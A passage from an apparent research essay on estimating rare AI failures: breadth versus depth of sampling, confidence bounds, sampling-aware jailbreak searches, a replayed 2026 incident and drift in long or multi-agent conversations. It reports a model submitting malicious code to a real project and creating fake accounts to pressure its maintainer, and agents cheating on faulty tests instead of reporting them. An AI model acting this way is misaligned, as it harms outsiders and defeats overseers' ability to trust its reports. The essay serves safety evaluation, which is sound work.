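| All, with p(x) = 0.0001 (case B) | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

For any model, if the total number of outputs is fixed, taking more outputs per prompt never raises the chance of finding a failure. Here p is the probability that an output from a given prompt is a failure, and R is the average of p over prompts. The probability that k outputs from one random prompt are all good is the average of (1 − p)^k over prompts. Because (1 − p)^k is convex, that average is at least (1 − R)^k, the probability that k outputs from separately drawn prompts are all good. So if prompts take no effort to obtain and are drawn at random from real traffic, one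 output per prompt gives the best chance of finding a failure.

The tester can still find out which kind of failure it was by resending each of the ten failing prompts ten times. This takes 100 more outputs, a thousandth of the number in the original test.

### When a test finds no failures

If n independent outputs contain no failures, the failure rate R is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This bound, called the "rule of three", is the R at which n outputs would contain no failures only 5% of the time. For small R, setting (1 − R)^n = 0.05 gives nR ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.

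Outputs from the same prompt are not independent draws from traffic, so n has to be smaller than the number of outputs. The usual correction is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the within-prompt correlation. The formula gives the number of separately drawn prompts, with one output each, that would estimate R with the same precision. The table applies the formula to a clean test of 1,000 prompts with 100 outputs each.

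| Within-prompt correlation | Effective sample size | Upper bound on R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | about 50,000 | 6 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | about 9,200 | 33 in 100,000 |
| 0.5 | about 2,000 | 150 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 in 100,000 |

As k grows, the effective sample size approaches m/ρ. With 1,000 prompts and a ρ of 0.1, it therefore stays below 10,000 independent outputs, however many times the tester resends each prompt.

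The correction describes variance, so using it in the rule of three gives an approximate bound. For rare failures, this bound is higher than the exact one, so it is cautious. If some prompts fail 10% of the time and the rest never do, the approximate bound is 33 in 100,000 and the exact bound is 30.

A more serious problem is that a test with no failures gives no information about ρ, because every score is zero whatever the correlation. The tester could borrow a value from an earlier model or from a milder, more common failure, but either value could be wrong for this one. Without such evidence, the only safe assumption is that ρ is 1, which makes the bound 3/m. Under that assumption, 99,000 of the 100,000 outputs in the example do not lower the bound on R.

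If a prompt produces a hundred good outputs in a row, its failure probability p(x) is below about 3% with 95% confidence. For a company whose app sends nearly the same prompt all day, this bound may be more useful than a bound on R.

### What a search can find and miss

Sampling more random prompts or more outputs will not find a failing prompt that makes up 1 query in 10 billion. A red-teamer may find it by searching for prompts that fail. However, Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to ever come up in practice, and can miss others because it covers the wrong kind of attack or stops short of the worst prompt.

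Some automated searches add a string of odd tokens to a request. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 strings of 20 tokens, so nobody will type a particular one by accident. If ordinary users are the only concern, a failure on that string is a false positive until somebody posts the string online and others paste it in. The search also gives no estimate of R unless the tester can weight each prompt by its probability in real traffic, as in importance sampling.

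A test can miss enough failures to make its safety ranking of models useless. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compared attacks hidden in the data an agent reads with attacks hidden in the schemas that describe its tools. Of 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order when the attack's location changed. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about 39 pairs, so a model's resistance to one kind of attack gave almost no indication of its resistance to the other.

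Red-teamers must also choose between many cheap prompts and fewer, better ones. Jones and colleagues simulated this choice with two Claude models as prompt writers, one costing 10 to 100 times as much per prompt as the other. Choosing by their forecasts of the worst prompt identified the better writer in 63% of 223 settings, against 54% for always choosing the writer that won more often. The forecasts were right 79% of the time when the two writers' highest p(x) differed by more than a factor of 100, so they are useful mainly for avoiding large mistakes.

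### Adding samples to a search

Many automated searches use nearly all their compute to improve the prompt, then take one greedy output. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) left five published search methods unchanged but sampled many outputs from the prompts they produced. They tested 100 harmful requests on four open models with at most 8 billion parameters. With the same compute, sampling raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. It could also match the original methods' results with as little as a hundredth of the compute.

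Sampling helped so much because it took little compute. One step of prompt search used as much compute as generating 35 to 392 outputs, depending on the method. Suppose a step uses as much compute as 92 outputs, and the current prompt has a p(x) of 0.01. Sampling 92 outputs instead of taking the step has a 60% chance of producing at least one failure. If p(x) is 1 in 100,000, that chance is only about 0.1%, and the attacker would do better to keep improving the prompt.

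Some of the apparent success of prompt search also came from repeated tries. When Beyer and colleagues compared the prompts from each step with the first one, only one method consistently found better prompts, though a second did so to a lesser extent. Even the best method mainly reduced refusals and did not make the compliant answers much more harmful.

One search designed for repeated sampling looked for prompts that made the model's first token less predictable, without aiming for any particular answer. On Gemma 3 1B, these prompts succeeded on 6% of requests when one output was sampled and 79% when 50 were. Such failures are rare in both input space and sampling space, because no ordinary user would send the prompt and it usually draws a harmless answer. A red-teamer who sampled one output per prompt would discard most of these prompts.

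An automatic judge scored the outputs, so false positives may have inflated the success rates at 50 outputs. The models are also small by current standards, and Beyer and colleagues did not test whether the gains carry over to larger ones.

### Why rankings change under repeated sampling

In the same experiments, with one output per request, the standard version of the best search method produced a harmful output on 20% of requests to Gemma 3 1B and 37% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 outputs per request, the figures were 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama, so Gemma looked safer than Llama when each request was sampled once but less safe when it was sampled 50 times.

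Only some measures can change in this way. Suppose model X always fails on 5% of prompts and never fails on the rest, while model Y fails 1% of the time on every prompt.

| Outputs per prompt | X: prompts with at least one failure | Y: prompts with at least one failure | Average failure rate, X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 5% and 1% |
| 5 | 5% | 4.9% | 5% and 1% |
| 100 | 5% | 63% | 5% and 1% |

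The share of prompts with at least one failure depends on k, the number of samples per prompt, but the expected average failure rate does not. Someone who sends each prompt once is safer with Y, but an attacker who can retry 100 times will get Y to fail on many more requests.

Two 2026 stress tests by Broadwater are harder to interpret. Broadwater gave four models 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, sampling at temperature 0 throughout. With three outputs per prompt, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 outputs per prompt, Gemma 3N E4B failed on 19.5% of outputs and GPT-OSS-20B on 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that a shallow test can hide large differences in reliability.

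Taking more outputs should not change the average, so it cannot fully explain the gap. Some of the gap comes from scoring. The short test gave half marks to answers that neither clearly refused nor gave harmful instructions, while the long test counted them as failures. But applying the short test's marks to the long test's results would give scores of 0.876 and 0.924, still well below the short test's reported scores. Chance is unlikely to explain Gemma's score, which is 0.10 too high when the short test's standard error is at most 0.03. The two tests must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how they combined the three outputs into one score.

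The companion paper supports this reading. With three outputs per prompt, Broadwater reports failure rates of about 32% for one model and 7% to 11% for the other three. Counting failures instead of averaging scores therefore separated the worst model without deeper sampling. He also reports that repeated sampling changed the ranking of the models, but the two with detailed figures, Gemma and GPT-OSS, kept their order. Their relative risk depended heavily on the definition of failure. Gemma failed 4.2 times as often as GPT-OSS if only harmful answers count, 11.4 times as often if missing refusals also count, and 2.5 times as often if gibberish counts as well.

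Publishing how often each task failed would make such results easier to interpret. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, runs each task four times and reports how many tasks had zero, one, two, three or four compromised runs. It includes only tasks whose harmless version the agent completed all four times, so that an agent's inability to do a task is not mistaken for safety. Suppose two agents each fail in 25% of runs. If one always fails on a quarter of the tasks and never on the rest, 25% of tasks will have four failures and 75% will have none. If the other has a 25% chance of failing each run of every task, about 0.4% of tasks will have four failures and about 68% will have at least one.

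Four runs are enough to distinguish those two agents over many tasks, but not to measure p(x) on a single task. According to the benchmark's notes, zero or four failures do not establish that a task's result is certain. Four failures out of four are compatible with a p(x) of 0.47 at 95% confidence.

A tester could also choose the number of attempts after seeing which number gives the preferred ranking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, recommends setting the number beforehand and reporting the success rate at several intermediate counts. The judge also has to stay the same, because in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, different judges gave sharply different success rates for the same set of repeated outputs.

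### Replaying an incident

On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* says that researchers had run one challenge 122 times across several models, with open internet access, and that in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs.

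In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. If the 43 runs were alike, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of some unauthorised action on this challenge was roughly 11% to 35%. This estimate groups together actions that varied widely in severity.

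In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the worst run. They started from a summary of the model's work just before it submitted the malicious code, and another model simulated the tool responses, so nothing reached the internet. To see what would stop the attack, they added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, for a total of 225 runs per model.

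With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs, which puts p(x) above 0.89 with 95% confidence. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. The true rate in that case could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, which is not negligible. "Continued" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out.

These rates apply to a model that has already taken most of the steps leading to the attack, so they are not the probability that Mythos 5 would attack someone when given the challenge from the start. Most full runs of the same challenge contained no unauthorised action, so whether the behaviour appeared in a given run depended on sampling. When runs began from the summary, the behaviour came close to case A. A developer who only replayed the incident would greatly overestimate how often the attack happens,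 while one who ran the whole challenge a few more times might not see it again.

Replaying this challenge could not show whether the problem was specific to it, so Järviniemi and colleagues also generated 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran each one two to five times per model. In each run, the model started from a summary of failed attempts to solve the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
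|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0 |

This is strong evidence that the original attack did not depend on one particular prompt. The effective sample size for Mythos 5 is between 100 and 500, depending on ρ, so the standard error of the 60% is between two and five percentage points. For Opus 5.5, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% if the runs were independent and 3% if repeated runs of the same scenario always gave the same result. GPT-5.5 had more runs per scenario, which lowers the first bound to 0.6% but leaves the second at 3%.

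These bounds don't account for differences between tests and real use. The newer Claude models raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, and Järviniemi and colleagues say this could explain the lower rates. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated, so its rate might also differ on the real internet.

Developers can also search existing logs for more cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers a separate set of incidents, describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

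Four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million, but that figure depends almost entirely on which transcripts were scanned. All four incidents occurred in one partner's hacking tests, which had accidentally been connected to the internet, and most of the other transcripts gave the model no comparable opportunity. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests with possible internet access found three incidents, or 1 in 47,000. Neither scan measured how often the model would repeat the behaviour in the same test.

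### When to start with breadth and when with depth

The best argument for starting with many prompts is that sampling more outputs per prompt cannot reveal a failing prompt that is missing from the test. For a fixed number of outputs, using more prompts also gives at least as precise an estimate of R, and the tester can resend the few that fail. Starting with many prompts is the better plan when representative prompts are easy to get, as they are for a company with permission to test on its own traffic.

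The best argument for depth is that new prompts are often expensive. An expert may need hours to write a realistic test case and agree on what counts as a failure, while another output costs a fraction of a cent. Let c be the cost of a new prompt, measured in outputs. The total cost is m(c + k), and multiplying it by the variance of the estimate gives a quantity proportional to

(1 − ρ)c/k + ρk + terms that do not depend on k

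This is smallest when the first two terms are equal, so the best number of outputs per prompt is

k = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ)

Survey researchers use the same formula to decide how many people to interview in each village. The number of outputs per prompt must be at least one.

| Cost of a new prompt | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 output | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 outputs | 100 | 30 | 10 |
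| 10,000 outputs | 1,000 | 300 | 100 |

For chatbots, generating another output takes much less effort than writing another good test prompt, so the formula often favours dozens of outputs per prompt instead of the usual one to three. For agents, a single run can take hours and cost far more than generating another scenario, so AISI's choice of 100 scenarios with a few runs each makes sense.

Sampling each prompt many times is also better when the list of prompts is fixed or the individual prompts matter. A developer who wants to know whether a model will ever explain how to make a particular nerve agent cannot replace that request with a more convenient one, and an attacker can send it thousands of times. A single refusal would be almost no evidence that the model will always refuse. Jones and colleagues also need p(x) for each test prompt to make their forecasts, though they suggest reducing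 the number of outputs by stopping early on prompts that are clearly not among the worst.

To prepare for a determined attacker, a red-teamer should start by searching for prompts that cause failures rather than sampling widely from ordinary traffic, because the attacker will not send ordinary prompts. The red-teamer should take several outputs from each promising prompt, since a prompt whose failure probability p(x) is 0.5 may still get a refusal on the first try. Once a prompt has produced a failure, resampling it shows whether the attacker has a reliable method or got lucky.

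## How a model's own outputs become unusual inputs in long conversations

Testers write or select most test prompts. In a long conversation, however, the model writes much of its own prompt, because each output becomes part of the input for the next turn. A rare output at one turn can therefore create a rare input that no tester has tried, and the model may often fail on that input.

At each turn of a conversation, the prompt contains the user's new message and everything before it, including the outputs the model has already sampled. By the hundredth turn, it contains 99 earlier samples, any of which could have been unusual. The whole text determines the failure probability p(x) at that turn, as it does for an answer that follows a chain of thought, but earlier sampling helped determine that text.

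The replay of the Mythos 5 incident is an extreme example, because an attack was far more likely in runs that started from a summary of the model's own earlier steps than in full runs.

Few tests include prompts like these. Even the simulated deployments that Williams and colleagues built from real conversations would mostly miss them, because an older model wrote the assistant's earlier turns, so the histories did not contain the new model's own odd outputs.

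### A two-state example

Suppose a conversation starts in a normal state, in which the model never fails. At each turn, the model has a 0.001 chance of writing something odd, such as a line of mock prophecy in reply to an ordinary question. Nobody would count that as a failure, but from the next turn on the conversation is in a drifted state, in which the model fails on 0.05 of turns. Suppose also that the conversation never returns to normal. If a is the chance of drifting and f is the chance of failing after that, then

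chance of no failure in n turns = (1 − a)^n + sum over t from 1 to n of (1 − a)^(t−1) × a × (1 − f)^(n−t)

When n is 100, the first term is 90.5%, the share of conversations that never drift. Each term in the sum is the share that drift at turn t and have no failure in the remaining turns, and these terms add up to 1.8%. The other 7.7% of conversations contain at least one failure.

| Turns | Conversations that drift | Conversations with a failure | Average failures per conversation |
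|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 3.1% | 0.06 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 7.7% | 0.24 |
| 200 | 18.1% | 16.5% | 0.93 |

A test of a million single-turn prompts would produce about 1,000 odd outputs and no failures. By the rule of three, the tester could conclude that the failure rate is below 3 in a million, which is true for first turns. But one in 13 conversations of 100 turns would contain a failure.

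The average number of failures is roughly a × f × n²/2 as long as few conversations drift. It grows with the square of the length because a longer conversation has more turns at which it can drift and more turns afterwards in which the model can fail.

Both kinds of rarity contribute to these failures. If only the opening message counts as the prompt, every prompt has the same 7.7% chance of leading to a failure within 100 turns, and sampling alone determines which conversations fail. If the prompt is the whole conversation so far at each turn, all the failures come from the 4.8% of prompts that contain an odd output.

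A developer who resends only the opening message from a complaint will never reproduce the failure on the first turn, but resending the whole history will reproduce it 5% of the time. If deleting the unusual output from the history stops the failures, that output was the cause.

### Compounding error

Researchers who train machines to copy human experts, for example at steering a car, have studied this problem since long before chatbots. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved the best-known result, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Suppose a learner makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that the expert gets into. Over T steps, its expected cost can exceed the expert's by as much as

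T²ε

where each step costs at most 1. At each of the T steps, the learner has at most an ε chance of making its first mistake. That mistake can take it into situations the expert never demonstrated, where it may get every remaining step wrong, and there are at most T of those.

With an ε of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 10 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later steps. Mistakes can grow with the square of the length, as in an example Ross and colleagues cite in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous prediction. Their formula for that example gives 4.7 mistakes for the same ε and number of steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this growth to the inability to recover after a mistake. It also notes that the extra cost cannot exceed the number of steps, T, so the bound is uninformative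 once T is greater than 1/ε.

When recovery is possible, Ross and colleagues show a tighter bound. The extra loss is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to the length. But ε is here the error rate in situations that the learner gets into. Their training method, DAgger, therefore runs the learner, records the situations it reaches, asks the expert what to do in them and adds the answers to the training data. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to train and test it on conversations that it has partly written.

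These bounds describe the worst case. They prove that errors can compound, but only experiments can show whether they do so in language models.

### Mistakes in the history

The most direct experiment is by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a long list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. At each turn, the user named a word and the model added that word's number to a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs.

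The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models were still prone to it. With an error-free history, the largest models remained nearly perfect at turn 100, so the length of the conversation could not explain their decline.

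This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers changed only the model's supposed past outputs. It doesn't show that one wrong answer in 100 turns would be enough, since they varied the overall share of wrong answers.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have the problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the pattern of the earlier text. Removing earlier reasoning from the prompt could also have helped. In models that do not reason first, removing earlier turns reduced the effect.

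### Getting lost in conversation

People often leave out information when talking to a model and supply it later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code and solving school mathematics problems. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn to the model being tested. In one problem, the simulated user first asks how long it will take before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then says in later messages how many snowballs he makes an hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

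The researchers tested 15 models and ran ten conversations for each instruction. Models scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces over a conversation than when they received the complete instruction at once. When they received all the pieces in a single message, they kept 95% of their score on the complete instruction, so rewording accounts for little of the drop.

The models' best runs got only somewhat worse, with the 90th-percentile score for each instruction falling by 16% on average. But the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100, so the same instruction could lead to a good result in one conversation and a poor one in the next. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered before they had all the information, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on their first answer.

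Those premature answers are far too common to count as rare samples. The experiment is good evidence that a model's own text can mislead it later, but it gives little information about how often an unusual output does so. The problem also depends on the task. Translating a document a few sentences at a time did not lower scores, because the models could translate each part without revising the others.

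Later studies found the same kind of loss in newer models and other settings. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell by 0.137, Grok 4.5's by 0.164 and the older GPT-4o's by 0.193. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports drops of up to about 30% when simulated users changed what they wanted. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found losses in systems that look up documents before answering, but at least one model kept nearly all its single-turn performance.

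In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses threads of questions from real patients, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones. This comparison is less controlled because follow-up questions may be harder.

### The model's share and the user's share

The loss could come from the model's earlier outputs or from the way the user supplies information. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues replaced each of the model's earlier responses with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its final answer again. This raised scores by 0.027 on average, recovering about a seventh of the average loss of 0.186 across the five models.

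That small average combines large effects in opposite directions. On tasks with a pass or fail result, the change turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Earlier outputs contain useful work as well as mistakes. Removing them raised scores by 0.22 on tasks that involve calling software functions but lowered scores by 0.13 on coding. In a smaller comparison, padding the replacements to the length of the original responses barely changed the benefit, so the benefit did not come from a shorter prompt.

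Li and colleagues also replaced one response at a time in conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. Of 157 failed conversations on pass-or-fail tasks, 76 succeeded after at least one of these edits. This resembles the two-state example, in which one output determines everything that follows. But they tried about six edits per conversation, so each conversation had several opportunities to succeed by chance. When they reran 60 of the edits with the largest effects twice more at temperature 0, only 43 gave the same kind of result every time.

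Users' messages stayed the same in all these replays, although a real user would have replied differently to a different response. The results therefore measure the direct effect of the model's text and leave out its effect on the user.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examined real conversations and found that models often did about as well without their own earlier responses. In mathematics problems spread over several turns, removing those responses recovered part of the lost performance. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the loss to a gap between what users mean and what models infer, not to a lack of capability. The two explanations are compatible, because a model can guess at something the user left out, and the guess then stays in the prompt with the user's own words.

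### Drift from the assistant persona

A model can also drift in character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures this in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers compared each model's internal activations when it answered as its usual assistant character and when it played other characters. The difference defines a direction, and the model's position along it indicates how closely it resembles the usual assistant.

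Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four topics. The models being studied stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with code or writing. They moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI, although nobody was trying to make them misbehave.

A separate experiment tested whether distance from the assistant persona makes failures more likely. In the first turn, Qwen 3 32B played one of 275 roles and answered a harmless question. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions. The further its first answer was from the assistant persona, the more often its second answer was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance explained only part of this, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave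 more harmful answers as the demon.

The result supports one part of the two-state example, that p(x) is higher in some unusual contexts. But because the researchers assigned these roles directly, it doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations lead to those contexts.

Users seem to cause much of this drift. The latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the model's position in its next response. Requests for practical help kept models close to the assistant persona, while emotional disclosures and demands that a model reflect on its own nature moved them away. If the latest message matters most, a user who switched from philosophy to a coding question might bring the model straight back to the assistant persona. However, the simulated users were replying to what the model had just written, so part of the apparent effect of their messages may come from the model.

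### When a model talks to itself

Two copies of the same model can hold a conversation without a user, so any drift after the opening message comes from the model. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic reported in 2025. When copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other, more than 90% of conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to spiritual themes, expressed in very few words and symbols. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, where an attractor is a state that a process keeps settling into.

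When two copies of a model talk to each other, they can reach an unusual context without either one sampling a rare output. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies in a slightly stronger version of the other's tone, so a small bias grows from turn to turn. Most long self-conversations can therefore end in a context that almost never appears in single-turn tests.

Ko and Geiping had copies of other models debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. They represented each message as a list of numbers that reflects its content and style. Conversations started close together and then moved towards a region characteristic of the model. Reruns with different random seeds ended in similar regions.

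One of Ko and Geiping's measures is weaker evidence than it appears. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own final messages. They interpret values above 1 as separation, but the ratio can never be below 1, and two models with identical distributions would score 2. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 4.08 indicates a distinct region, but four of the eight models scored between 1.50 and 1.84, which by itself shows little.

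### Agents that read each other's work

When several agents work together, one agent's rare output can enter the prompts of all the others. If each agent does something once in 1,000 runs, there is a 23% chance that at least one agent in a group of 256 will do it.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions prohibited cheating and required agents to report any task they could not complete. Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Agents in teams could read their teammates' submissions from the previous round. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

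Some of that difference could be because certain problems are easier to cheat on, for both the teammate and the agent, so Vaid also planted cheats in the shared record. The table shows the share of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Luna's 44% is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, probably because the team instructions said that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when their instructions included that sentence, even though they had no teammate's work to copy.

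When Vaid presented a cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with all 84 when the same cheat came from a teammate. A model's own past output can therefore influence it nearly as strongly as someone else's. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so its cheating rate there was below about 4% with 95% confidence.

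Permission explains only part of the cheating, because 59 of 172 agents that saw a cheat still cheated when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat. Agents that saw a cheat also saw code that passed the faulty test, which honest solutions always failed.

Vaid then placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. In the first round after the cheat, 11% of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the final rate to 12%. An evaluation that tests one agent at a time would miss this spread, just as a single-turn test misses drift.

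### Whether conversations recover

The two-state example assumes that a drifted conversation never returns to normal, and in some experiments this was nearly true. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six models through eight rounds of changes to the same program. Depending on the model, 40 to 73% of tasks lost some behaviour that had worked before, and later turns rarely restored it. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three other models reached the spiritual themes within the first half of their conversations and stayed on them.

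Clearing the conversation history helps. After Vaid's agents had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though no teammate's work was visible, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen an accepted cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Laban and colleagues similarly recommend that users who get poor results start a new conversation and put all the information in one message. Restating everything at the end of the old conversation recovered only about half of the lost performance for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

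Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift levels off. They compared the next-token probabilities of three open models with those of GPT-4.1 over eight to ten turns. The difference stayed within a fairly narrow range, and reminders of the goal usually reduced it. For Llama 3.1 8B, reminders lowered the estimated long-run difference from 20.4 to 17.6.

This is useful evidence that not every conversation steadily gets worse, but ten turns is a short conversation. Dongre and colleagues also infer a restoring force because large differences tended to shrink at the next turn. Random variation from turn to turn would produce the same pattern, since a lower value is likely to follow an unusually high one.

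Individual conversations can also remain in a drifted state for a long time even when the average levels off. If the model in the two-state example had a 0.01 chance per turn of returning to normal, the share of conversations in the drifted state would level off at 9%, but each drifted stretch would still last 100 turns on average.

### What sharpening does to drift

Lowering the temperature should make odd outputs rarer, and so conversations less likely to drift. But once a conversation has drifted, returning to normal may also depend on an unlikely output, which a lower temperature makes rarer too. Suppose drifting and returning are each a choice between two outputs. At T = 0.5, the odds formula gives the following results.

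| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of drifting, per turn | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Chance of returning, per turn | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Average length of a drifted stretch | 100 turns | about 9,800 turns |
| Long-run share of time in the drifted state | 9% | 1% |

Sharpening makes the drifted state much harder to leave, but it is still worthwhile because conversations so rarely enter that state. Only 0.01% of 100-turn conversations would drift. If the two chances are reversed, so that the model is more likely to drift than to return, sharpening raises the long-run share of drifted turns from 91% to 99%. Sharpening also does harm when something other than a rare sample causes the drift, such as a user's message or a teammate's cheat, because then only the chance of returning matters, and sharpening lowers it.

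Laban and colleagues studied a related question by varying the temperature of the model and the simulated user. The table shows the gap, in points out of 100, between good and bad runs of the same instruction.

| Conversation | Model's temperature | User's temperature | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 1 | – | 16.0 | 17.8 |
| Complete instruction | 0 | – | 6.8 | 2.8 |
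| Split over several turns | 1 | 1 | 49.8 | 41.0 |
| Split over several turns | 0 | 1 | 51.0 | 31.8 |
| Split over several turns | 1 | 0 | 38.5 | 35.8 |
| Split over several turns | 0 | 0 | 30.5 | 29.7 |

Greedy decoding made single answers much more consistent but had far less effect on conversations. With GPT-4o-mini, reducing the user's randomness helped more than reducing the model's. A gap of about 30 points remained even when both were at temperature 0, because a difference of one token in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

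These results are evidence against sharpening as a remedy for getting lost, although they don't directly measure how often conversations drift. A premature answer is often the model's most likely output, so greedy decoding will not remove it. Li and colleagues ran all their conversations at temperature 0, and every model's performance still dropped.

These studies do not test the other prediction, that sharpening makes recovery rarer. A direct test would give a model the same drifted history many times at several temperatures and count how often it returned to normal. Sinha and colleagues come closest to this test. They planted errors in the history and report that temperature did not affect how accuracy declined over a conversation, but they do not report recovery rates at different temperatures.

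### Estimating the risk of a whole conversation

Long conversations are expensive to simulate, so counting rare failures in them is even harder than counting failures in single outputs. Angell and colleagues propose extending importance sampling to conversations, though they have not tested this. The tester draws an opening message from real data. A less safe version of the model then writes each output, and a simulated user writes each reply. If yₜ is the output at turn t, the estimate is

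failure rate = average over simulated conversations of (product over all turns t of P(yₜ)/Q(yₜ)) × (1 if the judge finds a failure, otherwise 0)

P and Q are the probabilities that the original model and the less safe one give to the output, given everything said so far.

The method needs a simulated user because logged replies no longer fit once the model's outputs change. If the logged model refused a request but the less safe model agrees to it, the user's next logged message may complain about a refusal that didn't happen. The simulated user's probabilities cancel out of the formula because the simulator would reply in the same way to the same conversation, whichever model produced it.

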